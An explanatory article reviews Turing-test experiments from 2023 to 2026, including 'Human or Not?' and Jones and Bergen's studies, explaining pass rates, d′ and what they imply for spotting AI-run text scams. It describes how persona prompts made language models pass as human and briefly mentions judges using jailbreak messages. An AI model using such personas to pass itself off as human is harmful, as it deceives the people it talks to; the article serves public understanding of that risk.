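# How well people can tell whether they are chatting with an AI, and what this means for spotting scammers

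## How experiments measure whether people can tell

People who warn the public about online fraud often advise watching for scripted, evasive or unnatural replies when a stranger starts a conversation by text message. This advice assumes that readers would notice such replies. Since 2023, researchers have run many experiments to test whether people can tell when the writer is an AI system. Participants exchange messages with a hidden partner and then say whether it was a human or a machine. Results range from no better than guessing to catching the machine nearly every time. Part of this variation comes from how each team set up its test and what it counted, so a percentage from one of these experiments is hard to interpret without knowing both.

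### Turing's game

The experiments descend from a proposal by the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?" with a more precise one. He started with a game in which a man and a woman, both out of sight, answer written questions from an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. He called the hidden players "witnesses", a term researchers still use. The person who questions them, or who reads the conversation and gives a verdict, is called the judge, though some researchers keep Turing's term "interrogator".

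Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often when playing with a machine as when the game was between a man and a woman. His test therefore compared the machine's score with a human score. Several later claims that machines had "passed" were flawed because they left out the human score.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He presented this as a belief, and a few lines later he defended publishing conjectures as long as nobody confuses them with proved facts. His paper therefore gives little support to the many readers who think a machine passes the test if it fools 30% of judges for five minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates the test from the prediction, and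 treats the percentage, the time limit and the number of exchanges as settings that an experimenter can change.

A remark Turing made on BBC radio in 1952 points the same way. He said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. This is consistent with his forecast for the year 2000 if 70% was a milestone short of success, though he may also just have become more pessimistic in two years. Turing never fixed how long a game should last or how many games a machine should play, and scholars still disagree about the scoring. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, some use the 70% figure, others ask whether the machine beats chance at passing for the human, and others return to the comparison with the man and the woman.

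Before language models, the 70% figure mostly made weak programs look strong. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that began in 1991, put chatbots in front of human judges, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the judges could expose the entrants with a range of fairly unsubtle questions. In 2014 the organiser of a contest in London announced that the program Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test because 33% of the judges took it for human. There were only 30 judges, far too few to support a claim about the average interrogator. The program also played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in a second language, which gave judges a reason to forgive clumsy or evasive answers.

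### One hidden partner or two

Turing's 1950 game is a three-party test, in which the judge talks to one human and one machine at the same time and says which is the human. In a two-party test, the judge talks to a single witness and says whether it is human or AI. Turing also described this form, in a radio discussion published as Turing and Braithwaite (1952), *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* In that version, a jury replaces the single interrogator and judges many times. The hidden player is sometimes a real man, and the machine succeeds if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jury.

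Turing saw a weakness in this version. Jurors afraid of the embarrassment of being fooled might answer "machine" every time without proper thought. Such a juror would correctly identify every machine despite having no skill at telling machines from people. Including real people in the series reveals this, because the juror would get every one of them wrong.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) gives two reasons to think the three-party test is harder for a machine than the two-party test. First, the judge can compare the machine directly with a real person. In a two-party test, the judge has only a mental picture of how people write, which may be wrong or out of date. Second, every judge in a three-party test knows the base rate, meaning the share of witnesses that are machines, because exactly one of the two witnesses is a machine. In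 a two-party test, a judge may suspect that nearly all the witnesses are machines, or nearly none, and lean towards one answer for reasons unrelated to the conversation.

Jones and Bergen also argue that the two forms support different conclusions. Doing well in a two-party test shows that a machine is easy to mistake for a human, while being picked as the human half the time in a three-party test, against a real human, shows that it is indistinguishable from one. This distinction is fair, but the second conclusion applies only to those judges and those few minutes. The three-party form also makes judges divide a fixed time between two conversations.

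A scammer's target is in a situation much closer to a two-party test than a three-party one. The target has a single conversation on their phone, without a conversation with a known human to compare it to, and can't know what share of friendly strangers are machines. The target is worse off than a judge in a two-party test, because the experimenter tells the judge that the partner may be an AI. Three-party results are therefore better evidence of how well an AI imitates a person, while two-party results better show how an ordinary recipient would judge it.

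In tests since 2023, the machine has usually been a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text. It produces each message based on the conversation so far and a set of written instructions called a prompt. A persona prompt gives the model a human character and a casual writing style. The one Jones and Bergen used describes an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

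### Counting right and wrong verdicts

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. A three-party test needs little else. Researchers often report its results as the AI's win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the AI as the human. Accuracy and win rate add up to 100%, and a judge who guesses at random will average 50% on each.

Two-party tests are harder to interpret. Their results are usually given as a pass rate, the share of conversations in which judges call a witness human. In an earlier two-party study that Jones and Bergen cite, two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, had pass rates of 54% and 77%. These figures should be compared with the pass rate of real people in the same experiment, rather than with 50%, which is the benchmark in a three-party test. The human pass rate can be almost anything, since suspicious judges, for example, will call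 many humans machines.

What an AI's pass rate of 60% would show depends on how often real people pass in the same test. If real people pass 90% of the time, the judges can tell the two apart fairly well, since they doubt the AI four times as often as they doubt a person. If real people also pass 60% of the time, the conversations haven't helped the judges tell them apart. If real people pass only 45% of the time, the AI seems more human to the judges than real people do.

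To account for both AI and human witnesses, researchers use two measures from signal detection theory. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes the theory as applicable wherever people must tell two types of stimulus apart. The hit rate is the share of AI witnesses that judges correctly call AI, and the false alarm rate is the share of human witnesses that they wrongly call AI. Each rate is 100% minus the matching pass rate, so an AI that passes 60% of the time gives a hit rate of 40%, and humans who pass 90% of the time give a false alarm rate of 10%. The gap between the two rates roughly reflects how well a person tells the two types apart, and their sum roughly reflects how far they lean towards one answer (*Theory of Signal Detectability*, lecture notes, Appalachian State University).

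A plain subtraction would be a crude way to measure the gap, since ten percentage points near the ends of the scale are harder to come by than ten in the middle. The standard measure is sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The formula assumes that every conversation leaves the judge with some impression of how machine-like the partner was. These impressions vary, but those left by AI witnesses cluster around one average and those left by humans around another, and d′ is the distance between the two averages. The judge says "AI" whenever the impression exceeds some cut-off. A more suspicious judge sets a lower cut-off, which raises both hits and false alarms but doesn't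 change d′. For example, a judge who correctly identifies 84% of the AIs but also labels half the humans as AI has a d′ of about 1. A more trusting judge who identifies half the AIs and mislabels 16% of the humans has the same d′.

The table works the invented example through, with equal numbers of human and AI witnesses and an AI pass rate of 60% throughout.

| Pass rate of real humans | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | d′ |
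|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 10% | 65% | −0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.03 |
| 60% | 40% | 40% | 50% | −0.25 − (−0.25) = 0 |
| 45% | 40% | 55% | 42.5% | −0.25 − 0.13 = −0.38 |

A d′ of 0 means that judges cannot tell the two kinds of witness apart. A negative value means that they respond to a difference but draw the wrong conclusion from it. As an example of a high value, an observer in an exercise from WISE's *Signal Detection*, a university statistics tutorial, has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 30%, which gives a d′ of 1.81.

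The same theory can be used to calculate how much direct comparison helps. Under its usual assumptions, if half the witnesses are machines, a judge with a d′ of 1 and no bias toward either answer is right about 69% of the time when judging one witness at a time. The same judge is right about 76% of the time when comparing a human and a machine side by side. A gain of this size could not raise accuracy from near chance to near perfect, so a large difference between two experiments probably has another explanation.

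Another defect of accuracy in a two-party test is that it depends on the share of witnesses that are AIs. If only one witness in a hundred is an AI, a person who judges every witness to be human is right 99% of the time and never catches an AI. The hit rate and false alarm rate do not have this dependence built in, so they are easier to apply outside the laboratory, such as to someone's inbox.

### When judges do no better than chance

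Most experiments try to show that a difference exists, but the claim that judges "cannot tell" rests on looking for a difference and not finding one, which statisticians call a null result. Small experiments can easily produce null results even when judges can tell. Ten right verdicts out of twenty are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 30% to 70%, and narrowing that range to three points either side of 50% takes about a thousand games. Even a thousand games prove nothing about the machine if bored judges clicked at random, because random clicking also gives 50%.

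For this reason, some experimenters add a witness that anyone paying attention ought to catch. The usual choice is ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows hand-written rules instead of using a language model. It looks for keywords in what the other person has typed and responds with questions or stock remarks based on them. If judges can pick the human over ELIZA but not over a modern system, the failure has to do with the modern system. Judges picked ELIZA as the human in 23% of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and 17% of their fifteen-minute games, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

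These figures also limit how many verdicts could have been careless. In the worst case, attentive judges never chose ELIZA and careless ones guessed at random, so a win rate of 23% would mean that 46% of the verdicts were random guesses. Even then, considerable skill against a better machine would be detectable. If the attentive judges were right 75% of the time, overall accuracy would still be about 64%. A small skill could go undetected. The true share of random guesses is probably lower than 46%, since many judges who chose ELIZA had a reason for it. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude."

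ELIZA is very easy to spot, though. Catching it shows that judges were paying attention and that the experiment could reveal a large difference, but a slight one might still have gone unnoticed.

A win rate clearly above 50% is a stronger result and avoids most of these difficulties. Careless judges pull every witness's score towards 50% but cannot push it past. If a machine beats real people 70% of the time over a few hundred games, inattention can only have reduced its measured lead. Jones and Bergen tested for a win rate above 50% as well as for the null result, and note that they know of nobody who had proposed it as a requirement for passing.

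## One hidden partner at a time: the tests of 2023 to 2025

The largest test of whether people can tell language models from humans was a free online game. The Israeli company AI21 Labs ran it in the spring of 2023, as Jannai, Meron and colleagues describe in *Human or Not?* (2023). A player chatted for two minutes with either another player or a bot, and then guessed which it was. More than 1.5 million people played in the first month. According to ZDNET's *The 'Human or not' game is over*, over 2 million people had held 15 million conversations by the time the game closed, and the success rates had not changed.

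Players guessed right in 68% of games. They recognised 73% of their human partners and 60% of the bots, so the bots had a pass rate of 40%. That gives a d′ of about 0.87, a real but modest ability to tell the two apart. The three percentages fit together only if roughly four games in ten involved a bot, so a player who always answered "human" would have been right about 62% of the time, only about six points below the actual score.

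AI21 Labs had worked to make the bots hard to spot. Each had a persona prompt with a name, an age, a job, a home town and a manner of speaking. Many made spelling mistakes or used slang. The company gave them local news and weather, delayed their replies to imitate typing, and had some of them leave the chat when a player offended them. Several language models ran the bots, including GPT-4 and the company's own Jurassic-2. A few personas were jokes, including one that claimed to be the other player visiting from the future and a Moses who was recruiting for the journey to the promised land. The 40% pass rate is an average over all the bots.

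### How players probed, and how some posed as bots

Players had theories about what a bot could not do, and the designers had anticipated many of them. Jannai and colleagues found 26,000 conversations with bots in which the player remarked on spelling. Players identified the bot in only 54.7% of these, probably because they took typing errors as proof that their partner was human. Asking about opinions, religion or relationships left the success rate at about 60%. Players who asked about wars and other geopolitical conflicts did better, at 68%, though only 2,500 conversations included such questions.

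Some tactics seemed to work well with one kind of partner and badly with the other. The table gives the published rates for four of them, with d′ calculated from each pair of rates.

| What the player did | Bots identified | Humans identified | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 60% | 73% | 0.87 |
| Was very polite | 52.2% | 80.9% | 0.93 |
| Talked about social media trends | 55.4% | 79.7% | 0.97 |
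| Asked for something AI systems usually refuse | 64.9% | 74.8% | 1.05 |
| Was rude or vulgar | 63.6% | 76.2% | 1.06 |

Polite players recognised far more of their human partners than average and far fewer of the bots, mostly because they leaned towards answering "human". Their d′ was barely above average. Rude players, and players who asked for something a chatbot would normally refuse, did slightly better than average with both kinds of partner. The tactic may not be the reason, since players chose their own and more perceptive players may have sworn more. Rude bots also misled players, who identified only 52.1% of the vulgar ones.

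Some players pretended to be bots for fun, and variants of "As an AI language model" became some of the most common phrases in messages written by humans. Partners still judged 75.3% of the players who used them to be human, slightly more than the average of 73%. The players most often mistaken for bots commonly reused replies that real bots had sent them in earlier games.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, object that this strategy makes no sense in Turing's two-party version, where the hidden player does not judge anyone. In AI21's game, every player was both judge and witness. The objection matters for the 73% figure for humans because some of those people were trying to fail, so sincere players were probably a little easier to recognise.

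Other features of the game could have raised or lowered the figures. Players knew that some partners were bots and were trying to spot them, which should make them better at it than people going about their day. But they had only 20 seconds and 100 characters for each message, each side typically sent four or five messages, and nothing was at stake. The game also had no attention check, such as including ELIZA as a partner, though this matters less than it would if players had done no better than chance.

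### GPT-4 in San Diego

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, set up a public website in 2023 and changed several of these features. Conversations lasted up to five minutes, messages could run to 300 characters, and one person asked the questions while the other participant, the witness, only had to seem human. They created 45 AI witnesses, most running on GPT-4, with different prompts and settings. A program assigned the more successful ones to more games.

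The best GPT-4 witness passed in 49.7% of 855 games, as Jones and Bergen report in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). Human witnesses passed in 66% of 793 games. ELIZA managed 22%, slightly more than the best witness running on the older model GPT-3.5, at 20%. Some judges thought ELIZA too bad to be a current AI, and it had none of the eager helpfulness that people had come to expect from chatbots. (The figures in Jones and Bergen's first version, from October 2023, are different: 41% for the best GPT-4 prompt, 63% for humans and 27% for ELIZA.)

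GPT-4 passed in half its games with the best prompt and in 6% with the worst, though the worst was used in only 18 games. Jones and Bergen also gave GPT-4 one of the prompts that AI21 Labs had published, and it passed in 21% of 43 games, about half the average for the bots in AI21's own game. It may have done worse because the conversations were longer and had a dedicated questioner. The judges were also different people, and they tended to answer "AI".

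The winning prompt described someone young and a bit sassy who types in lowercase, makes spelling mistakes, never uses a full sentence when a word or two will do, and isn't really trying to convince anyone. Prompts with instructions to make more mistakes generally did better, but Jones and Bergen otherwise found it hard to say why one prompt beat another. The winner was a light edit of a prompt that had passed in 39% of games, changed mainly by telling the model to be less informal. Similar edits to other prompts did not have the same effect.

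Because the players were unpaid volunteers from social media, the experiment had some of the same problems as AI21's. Some human witnesses pretended to be machines. When few people were online, a judge might meet several AIs in a row and come to expect another. Jones and Bergen threw out 2,104 games in which the judge's last three partners had all been AIs. They thought some of this bias remained, and they called the result ambiguous.

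Their next experiment was smaller and much better controlled. For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and recorded their hypotheses in advance. Each person played once. About 100 were human witnesses, and the rest each questioned a human, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA for up to five minutes. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both used a lightly adapted version of the prompt that had performed best in 2023.

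Human witnesses passed in 67% of games, GPT-4 in 54%, GPT-3.5 in 50% and ELIZA in 22%.

GPT-3.5 did surprisingly well. With the winning prompt of 2023 it had passed in only 14% of 28 games, but now, with both models playing the same character, its pass rate was not detectably different from GPT-4's over 100 games each. The cause of the improvement is unclear, because OpenAI had released a newer version of GPT-3.5 in the meantime and the judges came from a different population. The stronger model's lack of a detectable advantage fits the reasons judges gave. In 43% of cases they cited linguistic style, such as spelling and tone, and in 24% social or emotional qualities, such as humour. Only 10% of their reasons had to do with knowledge or reasoning.

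These cues were unreliable. Judges gave an informal tone as a reason for answering "human" and too much informality as a reason for answering "AI". One judge was completely certain that a human witness was a machine, explaining, "Long time for responses, wouldn't tell me a specific place they grew up". The usual advice tells people to look out for slow, evasive replies like these.

Judges were right more often when they asked about logic or maths (78% of the time) or about human experiences (75%). Few asked about logic or maths, though, and more than a third made small talk. It also isn't clear that the questions themselves helped. Judges who accused their partner of being an AI were right 80% of the time, but they probably made the accusation because they were already suspicious. Judges who knew more about language models were slightly more accurate in 2023, mainly because those who knew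 nothing about them did worse, but there was no detectable difference in 2024.

### Does 54% mean that people cannot tell?

The title of the 2024 paper makes a flat claim, and whether the results support it depends on what the 54% is compared with.

Jones and Bergen compared GPT-4's pass rate with 50%, the rate expected by chance. Allowing for sample size, they put the true rate between 44% and 63%, a range that includes chance. ELIZA's range was 15% to 31%, below chance, so judges could catch a machine. They weren't choosing at random with GPT-4 either, since those who took it for a human were 73% confident on average. In practical terms, the title can be read as saying that people talking to GPT-4 did no better than a coin toss, recognising it 46% of the time.

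The comparison with real people, however, shows that judges did only slightly better than chance. They called GPT-4 an AI in 46% of games and called humans AIs in 33%. That gap corresponds to a d′ of about 0.34, and with equal numbers of AI and human witnesses, the judges would have been right about 56% of the time.

Jones and Bergen report p = 0.017 for the gap between GPT-4 and humans, meaning that a difference this large would turn up less than 2% of the time if judges treated the two alike. A standard comparison of 54 passes in 100 games with 68 in 101 gives a p of about 0.05, so the 2024 experiment alone leaves some doubt about the gap. The 2023 experiment leaves very little, because it found a gap of 16 points in the same direction over more than 1,600 games.

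The human pass rate is a better benchmark than 50% here, as in any two-party test. Three quarters of the judges in 2024 were talking to a machine, but judges answered "human" in about 48% of games, about what one would expect if they assumed an even split. If they had known the true proportion, GPT-4's pass rate could have dropped well below 50% without judges getting any better at telling it from a person.

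In 2023, Jones and Bergen described the human benchmark as the more stringent one. They worried that it might be unfair to the machine, which has to deceive while the human only has to be honest. That complaint is reasonable if the test is a contest of abilities, but it is irrelevant to whether a person reading the messages can see a difference.

The study appeared at a conference the following year as Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. This version had the same title, a second experiment, and a more careful abstract, in which GPT-4 passes "on some interpretations".

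### GPT-4o and the casual prompt

The second experiment used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) reports that 111 undergraduates at the same university played 616 games of up to five minutes for course credit, 395 with AI witnesses and 221 with human ones. They were right 64% of the time overall, 71% with humans and 60% with AIs.

These figures are almost exactly the same as those from "Human or Not?" two years earlier, even though the machines had improved. But the 60% is an average over ten AI witnesses (ELIZA and nine versions of GPT-4o with different prompts), and the differences between them were large, so the similarity doesn't necessarily mean that people had become no worse at spotting machines.

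Three prompts were used more often than the rest. The first was the casual prompt that won in 2023, with its slang and spelling mistakes. The second made the model sarcastic and moody. The third gave it no character and told it only that it was in a Turing test and should persuade the judge that it was human. With the casual prompt, judges took GPT-4o for human in 77% of games, compared with 71% for real people. Temtsin and colleagues report the same result as a hit rate, with judges correctly identifying this witness in 24% of 63 games. If those games are excluded, the students must have caught the other AI witnesses about two thirds of the time. *Judging the Judges* does not break down the live verdicts on the other two prompts, but people who read the transcripts afterwards took the sarcastic version for human 64% of the time and the version without a character only 30%.

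So the same students could find the same model fairly easy or very hard to recognise as an AI, depending on a few paragraphs of instructions. This comparison is cleaner than one between tests from different years, because the judges, time limits and models all changed together. That caution applies to the table, which sets the tests side by side.

| Test | AI witnesses | AI pass rate | Human pass rate | d′ |
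|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Human or Not?", 2023 | All bots | 40% | 73% | 0.87 |
| San Diego website, 2023 | GPT-4, best prompt | 49.7% | 66% | 0.42 |
| San Diego, paid participants, 2024 | GPT-4, casual prompt | 54% | 67% | 0.34 |
| San Diego, students, 2025 | All AI witnesses | 40% | 71% | 0.81 |
| San Diego, students, 2025 | GPT-4o, casual prompt | 77% | 71% | −0.19 |

Detection of the average AI witness hardly changed between the first row and the fourth, but detection of the best-disguised one fell. Anyone who wants to deceive people by text can try several sets of instructions and keep whichever works, as the researchers did, so the last row is a better guide than the averages to what a determined operator could have achieved with GPT-4o.

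The minus sign in that row could easily be due to chance. With only 63 games, the true pass rate of the casual GPT-4o could plausibly lie anywhere from about 65% to 85%, a range that includes the human rate of 71%. The students may have found it more human than people, just as human, or slightly less. Jones and Bergen had singled out this prompt in 2023, and it had done well again in 2024, so they were not picking the luckiest of many prompts after the fact. "People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human" describes this result considerably better than the result it was written to report.

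Temtsin and colleagues object to the character the model was given, which they compare to Eugene Goostman, the chatbot that posed as a Ukrainian teenager in 2014. The prompt tells the model to be young and sassy, not very knowledgeable and bad at maths. Such a character can plausibly dodge the logic and maths questions that were associated with accurate verdicts in 2024. This is a serious objection to treating the 77% as a measure of intelligence. It matters less for deception, because a deceiver can choose a convenient character. But an AI posing as a prosperous investor could hardly claim to be bad with numbers, and it might pass much less often.

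## A human and an AI side by side: the UC San Diego tests of 2025 and 2026

In two earlier three-party tests, where judges compared a machine directly with a real person, they caught older language models more than 90% of the time. In March 2025 Jones and Bergen circulated the results of a larger three-party test with newer models. The final version, with an extra experiment, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. Even with a person for comparison, judges picked the wrong partner in nearly three out of four games against one of the AIs.

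### How the games worked

The players were 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego, who took part for course credit, and 158 paid participants from Prolific. The students' average age was 21, and the Prolific participants' was 39. The students played first, and Jones and Bergen then repeated the experiment on Prolific to see whether the results held. They registered their hypotheses before each round of data collection, so they could not choose their main comparisons afterwards.

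Each person played eight rounds, four as judge and four as witness. The judge saw a split screen that looked like a messaging app, with one conversation in each half, and wrote first to both witnesses. Messages could be up to 300 characters long, and the software delayed the AI's replies according to message length. After five minutes, or earlier if they were ready, judges chose the witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. They did not find out after each round whether they had been right, so they could not learn from their mistakes.

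The conversations were short, with a median of eight messages, or about four from each side. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games after exclusions. They published the transcripts, and *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses 557 pairs of conversations to test automated judges.

There were six AI witnesses. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B, which anyone can download, each took part both with and without a persona prompt. The other two were GPT-4o, without a persona prompt, and ELIZA, which served as the attention check. Each judge was due to chat once with GPT-4.5 with a persona, once with LLaMA with a persona, once with one of them without a persona, and once with either GPT-4o or ELIZA.

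The versions without a persona still had help from their prompt, which told them that they were in a Turing test and should convince the judge that they were human. It also described the game, summarised recent news and supplied facts that the human players would know, such as the current psychology courses or the payment on Prolific. Jones and Bergen chose the two models and the persona after trying seven models and five prompts in an exploratory study, so the results below are for the combinations that had looked strongest.

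| AI witness | Win rate, students | Win rate, Prolific | Win rate, both | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 254 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 247 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | 141 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 133 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | 125 |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without it, GPT-4.5, one of the most advanced models of early 2025, did not do detectably better than a chatbot from the 1960s. GPT-4o came last, but it was never given a persona in this test, so its rank is weak evidence of how well it can pass as human. With the casual prompt, it had passed in 77% of the students' two-party games.

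### What counts as a pass

Jones and Bergen's main hypothesis was that judges could not tell the persona witnesses from real people. They counted a witness as passing if its win rate was not significantly below 50%, meaning that any shortfall could plausibly be due to chance.

This rule is lenient when there are few games. With the students, LLaMA with a persona won 49 games out of 108, or 45%, and passed. But with 108 games the margin of error is about nine points either way, so the students' true accuracy against LLaMA could have been anywhere from 45% to 64%. They would have had to be right in about 58% of the games for a conventional test to detect any ability to spot the AI. GPT-4.5 without a persona also passed with the Prolific group, winning 42% of 76 games, but it clearly failed with the students. Jones and Bergen therefore say the models did not "robustly" pass without the persona.

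GPT-4.5's 73% win rate is much more certain. It was significantly above 50% in both groups (p < 0.001 in each), and the true figure for players like these is probably between about 67% and 78%. Inattentive judges could only have lowered it. A handful of gullible judges couldn't have produced it either, because each judge met this witness only once.

Taken literally, the result means that judges could distinguish GPT-4.5 from people but usually mistook the AI for the human. Under the usual assumptions, 27% accuracy in a side-by-side comparison corresponds to a d′ of about −0.86, which is close in size to the 0.87 in "Human or Not?" but has the opposite sign.

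Jones and Bergen argue that a machine can seem more human than a person because judges have no direct access to humanness. Judges compare each witness with their own ideas of how people write and how AI writes, and a machine can match the first and avoid the second better than a typical person does. If both witnesses were human, judges would probably still favour one because of their personality or how they express themselves. On this view, a machine that beats most people does not fail the test by being different from them, any more than a better than average human witness would.

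The explanation also limits what the 73% shows. The human witnesses had no character to play, while GPT-4.5 had one that the researchers had selected for its success. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have equalled the model if they too had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old and use slang. Ordinary people don't follow such instructions when they write to strangers, though.

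### The students did better

All six AI witnesses had lower win rates with the students than with the Prolific group. Across all games, the students were right about 61% of the time and the Prolific participants about 47%. UC San Diego's announcement, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, says the students did slightly better, which understates a gap of about 14 points.

The gap between Prolific participants and students varied by witness. It was 19 points for LLaMA with a persona, too large to put down to chance, and six points for GPT-4.5 with a persona, which could easily be chance. LLaMA's overall win rate of 56% therefore averages two quite different results. Prolific participants picked it over the real person clearly more often than not, while students picked it about half the time or somewhat less.

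Jones and Bergen attribute the students' greater accuracy to common ground. Students at one university can ask each other about current slang or where to have lunch on campus, and a list of psychology courses in the prompt only partly prepares an AI for such questions. Students also asked logic and maths questions more often, while Prolific participants more often asked about emotions or tried to get a witness to say something taboo. This difference probably explains little of the gap in accuracy, though, because students were more accurate with every type of question except one.

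The students may have been better at recognising a fellow student, or they may have been easier to recognise as human. The design cannot separate these explanations, because each group supplied both its own judges and its own human witnesses. Even a perceptive judge could pick a slangy AI as the human over a 40-year-old on Prolific who writes careful, complete sentences.

Common ground did little to help the students against GPT-4.5, the strongest witness. In 69% of games, they picked it as the human over a student at their own university.

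### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Judges had only five minutes to divide between two witnesses, and more time might help. In the first two experiments, judges who spent longer on games with LLaMA were right more often, but there was no significant relationship between time and accuracy across all the witnesses together.

Jones and Bergen therefore ran a third experiment, with 205 people from Prolific and 396 games. The games lasted fifteen minutes, and judges could not end them early. The median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before. OpenAI had since retired GPT-4.5, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

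GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMA 56% and ELIZA 17%. Neither language model scored significantly below 50%, so both passed. The evidence that GPT-5 did better than real people is borderline, with a p-value of 0.023 that rose to 0.05 after correcting for multiple tests.

Jones and Bergen conclude that time pressure did not cause the five-minute results. All the judges in the third experiment, which used longer games, came from Prolific, so the fairer comparison is with the earlier Prolific group alone. LLaMA's win rate of 56% appears to support their conclusion because it equals its overall rate in the shorter games, but that overall rate also includes judges from outside Prolific.

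| AI witness | Win rate on Prolific, 5 minutes | Win rate on Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, then GPT-5, with persona | 76% | 59% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, persona | 65% | 56% |
| ELIZA | 27% | 17% |

All three rates fell. The drops for LLaMA and ELIZA could each be chance, but the drop from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is too large for that. Its cause is unclear because the model and the time limit changed together, and Jones and Bergen had picked the persona for how well it worked with the older models. My best reading of the table is that judges improved a little, either because they had more time or because people had become warier between the experiments. Their accuracy against the two language models rose towards chance but not above it.

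In the fifteen-minute games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate than those who exchanged fewer, but a much longer conversation might give a different result. Temtsin and colleagues object to fixed time limits, and in their own test, which had none, judges nearly always identified the machine. Jones and Bergen suggest tests of an hour or several hours, which would be closer to the long deceptions that worry them, though a scammer may write to the same person for weeks.

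### What judges asked, and what they noticed

Most judges did not interrogate anyone. In 61% of the five-minute games they made small talk, asking what the witness did for a living or had been doing that day. In half the games they asked about opinions, feelings or experiences, or tried out a joke. They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. (A game could fall into several categories.)

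Judges were most accurate in the few games where they said something strange, such as nonsense words or random keystrokes, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make an AI drop its instructions. Their accuracy was among the lowest when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Jones and Bergen point out that language models are trained on a great deal of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they may be able to imitate such answers easily.

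In the 2024 two-party test, however, people who asked about human experiences gave correct verdicts 75% of the time, one of the highest rates for any type of question. Newer models may answer such questions better, or one or both results may be noise. Either way, it would be unwise to base advice on a ranking from a single experiment.

As in the earlier tests, the ranking also shows only correlations, because Jones and Bergen did not assign any judges to send nonsense messages. Such messages may push a model outside the kind of conversation it handles well, or the judges who send them may be more skilful or already suspicious. Jones and Bergen suggest studying whether people can learn these techniques, which would require assigning some judges to use them.

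The reasons judges gave have the same weakness, and judges recorded them only after deciding. The most common type, at 27%, was linguistic style, such as a typo or a more "human" choice of words. Another 23% concerned the flow of the conversation, including complaints that a witness kept avoiding questions. Many judges cited a gut feeling they couldn't explain.

Verdicts were most accurate when judges gave one of two less common types of reason. One was how directly a witness handled questions, as when a judge complained that a partner always asked a question back. This partly supports the advice to notice evasive replies. But the averages pool all the AI witnesses, including ELIZA, which took part in 13% of the games and often replies with a question. Part of the accuracy may come from catching ELIZA, so the same sign may not work as well against GPT-4.5 with a persona.

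Some judges also took ignorance as a sign that a witness was human. As one put it, "They didn't know something that any AI should know." Turing expected that a machine would have to hide how good it was at arithmetic and chess problems. A language model now has to hide its general knowledge as well, which is easier with a persona. Bergen, quoted in UC San Diego's announcement, attributes the models' success partly to making the kinds of mistakes people make.

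### Knowing about AI did not reliably help

After their last game, players reported their age and education, how much they knew about language models and how often they used chatbots. None of these predicted accuracy consistently across the two groups. Among Prolific participants, accuracy varied with gender, the number of games a judge had completed and how intelligent the judge thought AI was, but none of these relationships appeared among the students. When researchers check this many characteristics, a few will often look important by chance. In the fifteen-minute experiment, no characteristic predicted accuracy.

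These checks could easily have missed a modest effect. Each person judged only four games in the first two experiments and two in the third, so luck accounts for much of the difference between people's scores. The players also rated their own knowledge, and Jones and Bergen did not recruit specialists. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that ordinary familiarity with chatbots gives strong protection, but experts, or people with practice and feedback, might still do better.

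Judges' sense of their own ability was also unreliable. Students who thought they had done well did tend to do better, but there was no such connection among Prolific participants.

### Is the persona a cheap trick?

The gap between 36% and 73% could mean that GPT-4.5 won with slang and lowercase letters. Jones and Bergen partly accept this objection because the judges paid attention to style. Their main reply is that a trick might make a machine plausible, but to pass a three-party test the machine has to seem more human than the actual person at least half the time. They conclude that a model cannot succeed on superficial tricks alone, although it can fail for superficial reasons.

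That conclusion is too strong. If judges decide largely by style, a machine can beat a real person just by matching the style they expect. Jones and Bergen's account of how GPT-4.5 outperformed people allows for this.

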